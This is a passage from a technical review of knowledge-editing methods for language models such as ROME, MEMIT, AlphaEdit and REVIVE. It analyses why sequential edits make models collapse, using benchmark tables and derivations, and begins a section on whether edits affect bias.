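At first the model's scores fell slowly, and it forgot a few of the earlier edits. Then, somewhere between edit 100 and edit 1,000, a single edit made it fail all four tasks and forget almost every earlier edit, and new edits became harder to make. When MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, this sudden failure began only after about 1,400 edits, and GPT-J kept its scores on the four tasks until then. GPT-2 XL, however, lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its sudden failure.

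The researchers then wrote the facts that had triggered sudden failure under ROME into fresh copies of the model. These copies collapsed at once, and the edited layer moved about 400 times as far from its original weights as in a normal edit. The same test with MEMIT caused no collapse, so MEMIT's failure depended on earlier edits, whereas a single fact was enough to break the model under ROME.

### Collapse after one edit

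Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to make each CounterFact edit, starting from the original model every time. A single edit caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each model, that is fewer than four in a thousand of the dataset's 21,919 facts.

One edit from outside the dataset added to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. When a user asked the edited model for a story, it wrote a few fragments followed by a long row of opening brackets. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, and from 50% to 26% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four continuations. Both of the lower scores are close to what guessing would give. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a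 passage, accuracy fell from 61% to zero.

These counts can explain when the longer sequences suddenly failed. If editing any one of 85 facts out of 21,919 destroys GPT-J, a random sequence will reach the first of them after about 260 edits on average, though some sequences will reach one much earlier or later. This fits the observed range of 100 to 1,000 edits, so the sudden failures under ROME can be explained without damage that builds up over time.

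### Perplexity as a warning sign

Locality scores can miss a collapse completely. Yang and colleagues give two examples from GPT-2 XL, which scored 70.8% on PIQA before editing:

| Edit | Locality | Fluency | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, an Apple product, now made by Microsoft | 1 | 612 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University's headquarters, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 643 | 68 | 70.8% |

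The first edit destroyed the model but got a perfect locality score, while the second got the worst possible score even though the model's abilities were intact. A locality test can miss severe damage because it covers few prompts and requires only short completions. Averaging makes the damage even harder to detect, because a few dozen collapsed models barely change a mean over thousands of edits.

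Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would catch a collapse, but it takes too long. MMLU alone takes 103 minutes on Llama 2 7B with fast inference software, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*. Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity on ordinary human text instead. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

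A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues drew their sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and found that as few as 50 were enough.

To test perplexity as a measure of general abilities, researchers produced 23 edited versions of each of the three models, with perplexities from the original level up to about 50,000. Ranking the versions by perplexity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, with rank correlations of at least 0.85 in absolute value. The correlations were weaker for two question-answering tasks on Llama 2, where scores fell to the level of guessing early.

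Yang and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeds 1,000, but a model can be seriously damaged well below that threshold. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2's perplexity had risen only from 37 to 100, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%, and its score on part of MMLU from 36.9% to 28.3%. Anyone who wants to preserve a model's abilities while editing it should therefore watch for much smaller rises in perplexity.

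### The error in the released code

The single-edit collapses came from the mistake that Gupta and colleagues found in ROME's released code. The code mixed the averaged key $k_\ast$ with the key from the bare prompt, here called $k_o$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_\ast - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_\ast)^T}{k_\ast^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

The intended formula has $k_\ast$ where this one has $k_o$. The trouble comes from the denominator, which is close to zero when the two keys are nearly perpendicular after weighting by $C^{-1}$.

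As a two-dimensional example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, the averaged key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the bare key $(0.9, -0.65)$. The denominator is $0.54 - 0.52 = 0.02$, whereas the intended formula would give 1. If $g$ is the gap $v_\ast - Wk_o$, the code adds $g$ times the row $(30, 40)$ to the matrix. This changes the layer's output by $(27 - 26)\,g = g$ for the bare key, as intended, but by $30g$ for the key $(1, 0)$ and $40g$ for $(0, 1)$.

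The edit succeeds on its own prompt but ruins the output for almost all other inputs, so reliability did not reveal the damage. If the averaged key were used throughout, the same two outputs would change by only 0.6 and 0.8 times the gap.

This explanation also fits a pattern Yang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where most of the destructive edits had a single common word as their subject, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft", at the start of the prompt. Such a word has nothing before it in the bare prompt but follows several other tokens in the averaged key. The two keys can therefore differ far more than they would for a longer name, whose last token always follows other words. The destructive edits to Llama 2 usually had names ending in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and this argument doesn't obviously cover them.

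Gupta and colleagues tested two corrected versions on GPT-J, one with the averaged key throughout and one with the bare key throughout. They made the same 5,000 CounterFact edits separately and then in sequence:

| Version of ROME | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate edits** | | | |
| Released code | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Averaged key | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
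| Bare key | 99.9% | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| **In sequence** | | | |
| Released code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Averaged key | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| Bare key | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

Scores on general tasks collapsed almost immediately with the released code. Either correction prevented this, and the size of the accumulated update then grew smoothly. A programming error caused this part of the damage, so it is not evidence for any view of how models store facts.

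### What remained after the correction

Gupta and colleagues write that the corrected model's general abilities and stability still declined over long sequences of edits, and they call this an inherent limitation of ROME. The edits also weakened. After a single edit with the averaged key, the new answer was on average 97.8 percentage points more probable than the old one. After 5,000 edits in sequence, the margin was 72.1 points. For neighboring subjects, the right answer's average margin fell from 26.0 points to almost zero.

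MEMIT calculates its update differently, and it too damages a model gradually. Li and colleagues edited two seven-billion-parameter models one fact at a time and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems:

| Edits | ROME: MMLU | ROME: GSM8K | MEMIT: MMLU | MEMIT: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | | |
| 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 45.9% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 45.8% | 14.4% |
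| 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 45.7% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 9.9% |
| 500 | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| **Mistral 7B** | | | | |
| 0 | 62.3% | 40.0% | 62.3% | 40.0% |
| 20 | 61.5% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 41.2% |
| 50 | 38.6% | 16.7% | 62.1% | 39.7% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 24.6% | 1.7% |
| 500 | – | – | 0% | 0% |

After 10,000 edits in sequence, the models Li and colleagues tested returned only empty or random text. Guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions would score about 25%, so scores near zero mean that the model no longer gives a usable answer. They scored ROME only up to 100 edits.

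Llama 2's answers to one GSM8K problem got worse as edits accumulated. In the problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second, for a total of 366. Llama 2 still gave the correct total after ten edits with either ROME or MEMIT. After 50 ROME edits, it multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9, and after 100 it repeated "4." endlessly. After 100 MEMIT edits, it correctly calculated the third month's 126 downloads but gave that number as the total.

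Li and colleagues report that after 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost almost a third of its GSM8K score but less than two points on MMLU. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that editing harms different abilities about equally. Arithmetic may have suffered first because a chain of calculations fails if any step goes wrong.

Studies of the same model disagree about how many edits it takes for general abilities to decline. Li and colleagues found Llama 2 ruined after 100 ROME edits, whereas Yang and colleagues found it almost unharmed after 107, with its score on part of MMLU falling from 36.9% to 36.8%. Yang and colleagues had excluded facts that cause collapse when edited alone. But a random sample of 100 facts has only about a 9% chance of including any of the 21 such facts known for Llama 2, so their exclusion is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With MEMIT, Ma and colleagues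 report task scores near zero after 100 edits from zsRE, while Li and colleagues found little loss after the same number from CounterFact.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether earlier edits still held in the final model. After a few hundred edits with ROME or MEMIT, many of the earlier ones no longer held in Llama 2. Locality also fell, and models with low locality did badly on general tasks too. Changing the definitions of concepts did more harm than changing facts. After 100 concept edits with ROME, Llama 2 answered fewer than 1% of open questions correctly.

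A model may keep its general abilities only because the edits failed. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 107 facts in GPT-2 XL, chosen because editing them can damage a model. Perplexity barely rose, but only 23 of the edits succeeded. Failed edits might also explain why results for MEND conflict. Li and colleagues found Llama 2's scores unchanged after 1,000 MEND edits but did not report how many of the edits worked, while Ma and colleagues found that the scores fell sharply after 20.

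### Model size

Ma and colleagues report that larger models lose more of their general abilities. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) performed about as well as before, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B scored near zero. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

GPT-2 XL's scores also had little room to fall. In tests by Li and colleagues, it scored 21% on MMLU and 1.4% on GSM8K before any edits. Its MMLU score was still 21% after 1,000 MEMIT edits, which shows that it could still produce answers but not that it had kept any knowledge. With PMET, the order was reversed, and GPT-2 XL scored zero after 50 edits while Llama 2 was almost unharmed after 1,000.

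Li and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that larger models resist damage better. Their test was better designed, because it compared models of different sizes from one family, Pythia. The table gives MMLU scores:

| Pythia model | Unedited | 10 ROME edits | 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4% | 0% | 24.7% |
| 410M | 26.1% | 0% | 26.3% |
| 1B | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2.8B | 28.0% | 22.7% | 25.6% |
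| 6.9B | 25.7% | 1.9% | 25.6% |
| 12B | 26.2% | 2.6% | 25.9% |

The results do not support the conclusion. After ten ROME edits, the two largest models did much worse than the two mid-sized ones, and after 50 edits every model scored near zero. MEMIT edits made little difference at any model size. All six models were close to guessing before the first edit, so the test could detect when a model stopped answering but could hardly detect smaller losses. The MEMIT scores for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are also identical on all four benchmarks at every number of edits, which suggests a copying error.

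Li and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, slows the decline. This held for Llama 2 edited with MEMIT, where the tuned model's GSM8K score fell from 20.3% to 18.5% after 100 edits. But after 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned Mistral scored zero on every benchmark, while the untuned version could still answer some questions.

The editing method has a clearer effect than model size. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored near zero after 300 MEMIT edits. The same model kept its original scores through 3,000 edits when Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit in batches of 100. None of the models in these comparisons had more than 12 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about models that are much larger.

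## Why repeated edits make a model collapse

The error in ROME's released code cannot be the whole cause of collapse, because ROME and MEMIT still damage a model gradually when the code works as intended. Researchers have proposed two explanations for the remaining damage. One is that repeated edits enlarge the edited weight matrices until their output overwhelms that of the rest of the model. The other is that edits disturb a few directions in those matrices that general abilities depend on, so even a small change can do harm. Which explanation is right affects what collapse shows about how models store facts. Excessive growth would be a fault in how the editor adds up its changes, but if facts and abilities depend on the same directions, that would be a property of the model.

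### Growing weights

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, tracked this norm while writing 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100. AlphaEdit doubled the norm of the edited matrices, and MEMIT raised it more than tenfold.

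Such growth matters because a transformer adds up the outputs of all its modules. If $h^0$ is a token's input vector, $a^l$ the output of the attention module in layer $l$ and $m^l$ that of the feed-forward module, the vector after the last of $L$ layers is

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

If one term grows much longer than the others, the sum turns toward it. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45 degrees from each. If one becomes ten times as long, the sum lies only about 6 degrees from it. The model then rescales the sum before predicting a word, which shrinks the contribution of every other module.

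Gupta and colleagues ran the edited models on 30,000 Wikipedia examples and compared the lengths of the modules' output vectors. Layer 8 accounted for 1% of the total length in the original Llama 3, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT had edited accounted for 85%. In this explanation, the edits succeed partly because the edited layers override information from elsewhere in the model, and general abilities fail because they depend on that information. It is close to the view that an edit overrides the old fact without removing it.

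Gupta and colleagues observed that the norm rose with every update. Liu and colleagues, who edited one fact at a time, found that it rose over the long run but could drop sharply from one edit to the next, especially in GPT-J.

### Holding the weights down

If growth causes collapse, limiting it should prevent collapse. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty $\lambda_n\|W'-W\|^2$ to MEMIT's objective, which changes the update to

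$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(\lambda_p K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$$

They also shortened the search for each new value. The usual search makes the new answer far more probable than the model's ordinary facts. Llama 3 gave its own facts an average probability of 0.49 and MEMIT's edited facts 0.77. With early stopping, the search ends as soon as the new answer is the top prediction in every context it uses, which lowered the figure for edited facts to 0.41. The combination of penalty and early stopping is called ENCORE. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the scores on CounterFact were as follows:

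| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 561 |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 524 |

The penalty kept the edits from failing, but the generated text stayed as repetitive as after plain MEMIT. Llama 3 kept its general abilities through 10,000 edits only with both changes, while in Llama 2 the penalty alone brought most of the benefit. On GPT-2 XL, the penalty barely changed any editing score, and it also helped less when combined with AlphaEdit. Norm growth therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

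The penalty is also an imperfect test of size because it changes an update's direction too. It adds the same number, $\lambda_n$, to every eigenvalue of the matrix that MEMIT inverts. This hardly reduces changes along directions that are common in ordinary text, where the eigenvalues are already large, but strongly reduces changes along rare ones.

### PRUNE and the condition number

Ma and colleagues had earlier proposed a related restraint, called PRUNE, based on the condition number of the edited matrix. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest:

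$$\kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The condition number of an invertible matrix limits how much a relative error in the input can grow in the output. For example, $W = \text{diag}(2, 1)$ has a condition number of 2. For the key $(0, 1)$, an error of $(0.01, 0)$ changes the output by 2% of its length. If edits turn the matrix into $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, the same error changes the output by 100% of its length, even though the output for the exact key is unchanged.

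PRUNE shrinks any singular value of the update that exceeds the largest singular value of the original matrix. This stops any one direction from growing without limit, but many directions can still grow up to the cap. Liu and colleagues object that the argument describes the matrix at one moment rather than how it changes over a sequence of edits. They applied PRUNE and three similar restraints to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored past edits, and each delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

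### A sequential update that equals the batch solution

Batch editing can write 10,000 facts without causing collapse, so Liu and colleagues looked for a sequential rule that gives the same weights. Let $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ be the gap between the wanted value for key $k_i$ and the value that the original matrix $W_0$ returns. With weights $\lambda_1$ on the new facts and $\lambda_2$ on the old ones, the batch solution for the first $j$ edits is

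$$\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}, \quad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^T, \quad A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^T + \lambda_2K_0K_0^T$$

One more edit adds $\lambda_1r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ to $B_j$ and $\lambda_1k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ to $A_j$. Since $B_j = \Delta_jA_j$, the new $B$ is

$$B_{j+1} = \Delta_j\,(A_{j+1} - \lambda_1k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T) + \lambda_1r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$$

and multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ gives the batch-equivalent update:

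$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r_{j+1} - \Delta_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The term $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ is the change that earlier edits made to the value for the new key. Subtracting it prevents the editor from making the same change again.

Two simpler rules leave this subtraction out. A history-agnostic rule, such as MEMIT applied repeatedly, also leaves the keys of past edits out of $A_{j+1}$. A history-regularized rule includes those keys, which makes later edits more cautious. Liu and colleagues count AlphaEdit among the history-regularized methods. They prove an upper limit on how far the norm can rise above its original level after $t$ edits with each rule:

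| Rule | Limit on growth | Scalar example, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | 50 |
| History-regularized | $\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | about 4.2 |
| Batch-equivalent | $\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | about 0.99 |

Here $C_r$ is the length of the longest gap, $C_k$ is the length of the longest key, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$, and $\alpha$ is a positive lower limit on how much the keys use each direction on average.

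The limits differ because the rules combine the edits differently. When the editor ignores history, every edit can be as large as the first, so the total change can grow linearly. With history in $A$, edit number $s$ can add at most $C_rC_k/(s\alpha)$, so the total grows at most logarithmically, like the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$. The batch-equivalent rule in effect recomputes the total change from the original weights each time. The combined sizes of the gaps and of the keys each grow at most like $\sqrt{t}$, while the inverse of $A$ shrinks like $1/t$, so the limit on their product does not grow with $t$.

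The last column of the table comes from a case with a single weight. Every key and every gap is 1, and the old knowledge also contributes 1 to $A$. A history-agnostic editor adds $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ at every edit, for a total of 50 after 100 edits. A history-regularized editor adds a total of $1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/101$, or about 4.2. The batch solution is $100/101$, or about 0.99.

All 100 edits in this example have the same target, an output one unit higher than the original. The two simpler rules overshoot because they keep using a gap of 1 even after the output reaches that target. If they computed the gap from the current weight to the fixed target, the history-agnostic rule would approach 1 without passing it, and the history-regularized rule would give exactly $100/101$. Real edits have different keys and targets, so the example exaggerates the contrast, but it shows a possible source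 of runaway growth.

The proofs also assume that keys and gaps stay below fixed lengths. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights when a model nears collapse, so the measured norms can explode despite the limits. With history-regularized MEMIT, the norm shot up around 6,000 edits, just as sentiment classification and the editing scores fell sharply.

### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

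The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had the following scores on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, during 10,000 single CounterFact edits:

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | MMLU | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% |

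General abilities hardly changed. Every score on a general task is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit tests of 200 questions. On a test of that size, a two-point drop on MMLU would mean four fewer correct answers. The edited matrices still grew moderately. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the norm rose from 170 to 212 in layer 4 and by 4% to 12% in the other four edited layers.

The low locality scores do not necessarily show damage, because they count only top predictions, and even an unedited model often fails that test on CounterFact's open-ended prompts. Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B. The nearest comparison is on Llama 3, where GRACE and SERAC, two methods that leave the weights unchanged, both scored 21.6%. SERAC's reliability there was zero, so its score is probably close to that of the unedited model. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8%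 on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, so it caused little loss of locality by this measure. Qwen3-8B lost about a fifth of its remaining locality between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, but the loss from the first 1,000 is unknown without a baseline.

The result partly supports the view that better methods will remove the damage. An editing method can write thousands of facts into the same few matrices, one at a time, and leave general abilities nearly intact. But it reproduces the batch solution, so it also has the side effects of batch editing.

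The equivalence also requires the editor to compute every key and wanted value from the original weights and to treat the edited layers as independent. MEMIT's usual procedure breaks the second condition because it edits the layers in order. When Liu and colleagues used that procedure on Qwen3-8B, reliability after 10,000 edits was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for batch editing. It rose to 93.8% when they searched for each wanted value on the current model instead of the original, which breaks the first condition.

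Rounding errors also accumulate. Three ways of computing the same update gave different results on Qwen3-8B:

| Computation | Reliability after 2,000 edits | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update both the inverse of $A$ and the weights recursively | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Recompute the inverse, update the weights recursively | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| Recompute the whole change from the original weights | 97.6% | 91.3% |
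| Batch editing | 97.6% | 91.3% |

Only the last sequential version matched batch editing, but the fully recursive version is faster, so an editor has to choose between exactness and speed. The fully recursive version took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT and 28 for PRUNE.

### Directions that carry general abilities

Zhang and colleagues started from the structure of the matrix instead of its size. Any matrix is a sum of simple input-output mappings:

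$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^T$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and gives a result along the output direction $u_i$. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

To find out which directions general abilities depend on, researchers rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 using only the terms with the largest singular values, then tested the model on paraphrase detection, grammatical judgment and inference. The top terms that together made up 5% of the sum of all singular values recovered 62.6% of the original performance. Each task has only a few possible answers, so guessing may account for some of that.

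Their next experiment compared disturbances in different directions. They divided the directions into ten groups, from dominant to weak, each with a tenth of the summed singular values. They then added random noise to one group of input directions at a time, scaled so that the change to the matrix always had the same Frobenius norm. Although the changes were equal in size, noise in the top two groups sharply reduced the model's general abilities, while noise in the bottom three had little or no effect.

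However, equal changes to a matrix can change its output by different amounts. A change $\Delta$ moves the output for a key $k$ by $\Delta k$, so if ordinary keys mostly pointed along the dominant input directions, noise there would do more harm even if general abilities did not depend on those directions. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem by adding noise to groups of output directions, with each group receiving a random mixture of all the inputs. The noise then moves the output for a given key by about the same distance on average, whichever group receives it. Zhang and colleagues again found that noise in the dominant group did the most damage, which is better evidence that these directions matter for general abilities.

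### What happens to them during editing

Zhang and colleagues then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The dominant directions gradually turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their original orientations in the last round. By then, the model had almost completely collapsed.

This match in timing is weaker evidence than the noise experiments. General abilities began to fall quickly after round 10, but a broader measure of similarity, which compares the dominant parts of the two matrices as a whole, dropped sharply only after about round 15. Growth alone can also make the dominant directions appear to change. For example, if edits turn $\text{diag}(3, 1)$ into $\text{diag}(3, 10)$, the dominant direction turns 90 degrees, from the first axis to the second, but the output for the key $(1, 0)$ stays the same.

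### REVIVE

A better test is to keep edits away from the dominant directions and see whether the model survives. Zhang and colleagues built a filter called REVIVE that works on the output of any editing method. It takes the smallest number of leading directions that hold a chosen share of the summed singular values, usually 10%, and puts them into the columns of $U_d$ and $V_d$. It then removes every part of the update that reads from or writes to those directions:

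$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_dU_d^T)\,\Delta\,(I - V_dV_d^T)$$

They made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, with and without the filter. The first three columns of scores are for CounterFact:

| Method | Generalization | Locality | Fluency | Reliability on zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4% | 89.7% | 635 | 35.7% |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 522 | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 603 | 83.5% |
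| PRUNE | 55.7% | 48.6% | 571 | 0% |
| PRUNE with REVIVE | 69.5% | 54.8% | 571 | 56.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 506 | 90.6% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 616 | 93.4% |

Models edited with plain MEMIT performed near zero on general tasks after 3,000 edits, while those edited with REVIVE kept about 86% of their original performance on average after 10,000. The filter also worked with MEND, which computes its updates differently. After 1,000 single edits to GPT-J, MEND's reliability on zsRE was zero without the filter and 81.2% with it.

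REVIVE protected general abilities much better than it protected neighboring facts. Locality still fell by more than 27 points with every method in the table. Protecting more directions reduced this spillover but weakened the edits. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 5% to 30% with MEMIT, locality on CounterFact rose from 59.7% to 71.9%, while generalization fell from 86.0% to 67.6%. Facts about different subjects seem to share directions that an editor needs, as the shared-weights view implies, whereas general abilities seem to depend mostly on directions it can avoid.

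### Why AlphaEdit fails in the end

AlphaEdit preserved Llama 3's general abilities through 3,000 edits in the original experiments, but longer sequences of edits make the model collapse with this method too. Zhang and colleagues saw the model's scores on general tasks fall to zero after 8,000 CounterFact edits.

They attribute this to how AlphaEdit chooses which directions to protect. It uses sampled keys, which show what inputs the layer receives, rather than the weight matrix itself, so edits can still change the matrix's dominant singular directions. In their measurements, these directions moved little at first, but after 10,000 edits the best match between a dominant direction and any original one had a cosine similarity below 0.3.

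AlphaEdit's approximate guarantee for ordinary keys also weakens as the accumulated update grows, even if each batch of edits disturbs those keys only slightly. Both explanations of collapse therefore apply to AlphaEdit.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) suspected a third cause, interference between the edits themselves. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each edit adds some noise to the values of others, and the noise accumulates. Cao and colleagues extended AlphaEdit into a method called DeltaEdit, which makes new updates orthogonal to earlier ones to reduce such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 after 3,000 single CounterFact edits:

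| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 93.8% | 84.8% | 64.4% |
| DeltaEdit | 98.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 99.4% | 93.5% | 64.4% |

DeltaEdit raised locality by 14 points, while REVIVE did not raise it. This suggests that much of the spillover to neighboring facts comes from edits piling up on one another and has little to do with the dominant directions.

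These results also conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that AlphaEdit fails after about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3. Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model and a stricter measure of success, but a reliability of 93.8% after 3,000 edits is still hard to reconcile with failure at 2,000. The choice of facts also affects how well editing works. After 10,000 zsRE edits in batches, AlphaEdit's reliability was still 90.6%, perhaps because the answers in zsRE are true and the unedited model already gave about a third of them.

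### Telling the two explanations apart

REVIVE's success does not settle whether size or direction causes collapse, because its filter on the direction of updates also limited how much the weights grew. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one edited matrix from 106 to 20,947. With REVIVE, it reached only 163. ENCORE does not settle the question either, because its penalty on the size of updates also changes their direction.

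Removing a fixed part of each update probably wouldn't reduce the total growth this much on its own. More likely, the two kinds of damage reinforce each other. Once edits disturb the dominant directions, the model's internal vectors become less orderly, and later edits may need larger changes to produce the new answers. Larger changes disturb the dominant directions further and increase the edited layers' outputs relative to those of other layers. If so, the explanations describe different parts of one process.

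The noise experiments are the clearest evidence that direction is a separate cause, but they used random disturbances of a single fixed size. A sharper test could use real edits. An experimenter could scale up the accumulated update from REVIVE, which avoids the dominant directions, to the norm of MEMIT's update, and scale MEMIT's update down to the norm of REVIVE's, leaving both directions unchanged. If direction causes the damage, the enlarged REVIVE update should leave general abilities intact and the shrunken MEMIT update should still damage them. If size causes it, the results should be reversed. Avoiding the dominant directions probably cannot protect a model from updates of every size, because a layer whose output has a large enough norm will dominate the final sum whatever its direction.

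## Whether the damage reaches bias, safety and honesty

An edited model could keep its MMLU score and still become more biased, less safe or less honest. The usual tests of general abilities cover knowledge, arithmetic and simple judgments about text. They do not measure how a model describes women or foreigners, whether it refuses harmful requests, or whether its answers match what it represents as true. There is less evidence on these questions than on general abilities, and changes in behavior are often hard to distinguish from ordinary spillover or early collapse.

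### Which people the errors affect

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, tested whether editing harms some groups of people more than others. Their dataset, SeeSaw-CF, contains 3,516 edits to a person's field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language. They edited GPT-J with MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning. They also used MEMIT on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models.

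One test checks whether editing a fact about one person affects the model's answers about others. Suppose an edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The test then prompts the model for the native language of English speakers such as Barack Obama, and subtracts the probability of "Dutch" from that of "English". If the difference is smaller after the edit, the edit has reduced the model's confidence in the right answer.

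CounterFact's locality prompts would be about Dutch speakers instead. In the most familiar kind of spillover, the model also gives the new answer for other people. That would raise its confidence that Obama speaks English, so a drop in confidence must have another cause. For example, the two keys could overlap negatively, so that the edit moves Obama's value in the opposite direction.

Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models become less confident about Asian and African people in particular. After MEND edits to citizenship, GPT-J became less sure of the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries, while citizens of North American countries were less affected. But constrained fine-tuning did the most harm to facts about North Americans and Europeans, and after MEMIT edits, three of the five models lost more confidence about men than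 about women.

The instruction-tuned Mistral was the most affected model. Its confidence fell in 10 of 30 combinations of racial group and property, 9 of 35 for geographic origin and 3 of 8 for gender. The harm was uneven, but the groups affected depended on the model and the method.

A second test asks about other facts concerning the edited person. The table shows how often GPT-J ranked the right answer first among a list of candidates:

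| Edited property | Property tested | Unedited | Constrained fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Citizenship | Gender | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Halevy and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of strong gender and nationality biases. In GPT-J, changing a person's gender harmed the model's knowledge of their work more than changing their birthplace or citizenship did. In Llama 2, however, MEMIT edits to gender lowered accuracy on questions about a person's work by 32 points, and edits to birthplace lowered it by 38. This looks like the general damage to facts about the edited subject that Takahashi and colleagues measured in models with no demographic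 categories. Accuracy also doesn't show which wrong answer replaced the right one. If an edit from male to female turned a physicist into a nurse or a secretary in the model's answers, rather than a chemist, that would be better evidence of gender bias.

### What edited models write about people

Free text provides some of this missing evidence. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of passages that GPT-J had written before and after MEMIT edits. They judged whether each of seven flaws, such as sexism or xenophobia, was more present before or after the edit. A positive average means the flaw was more common after the edit.

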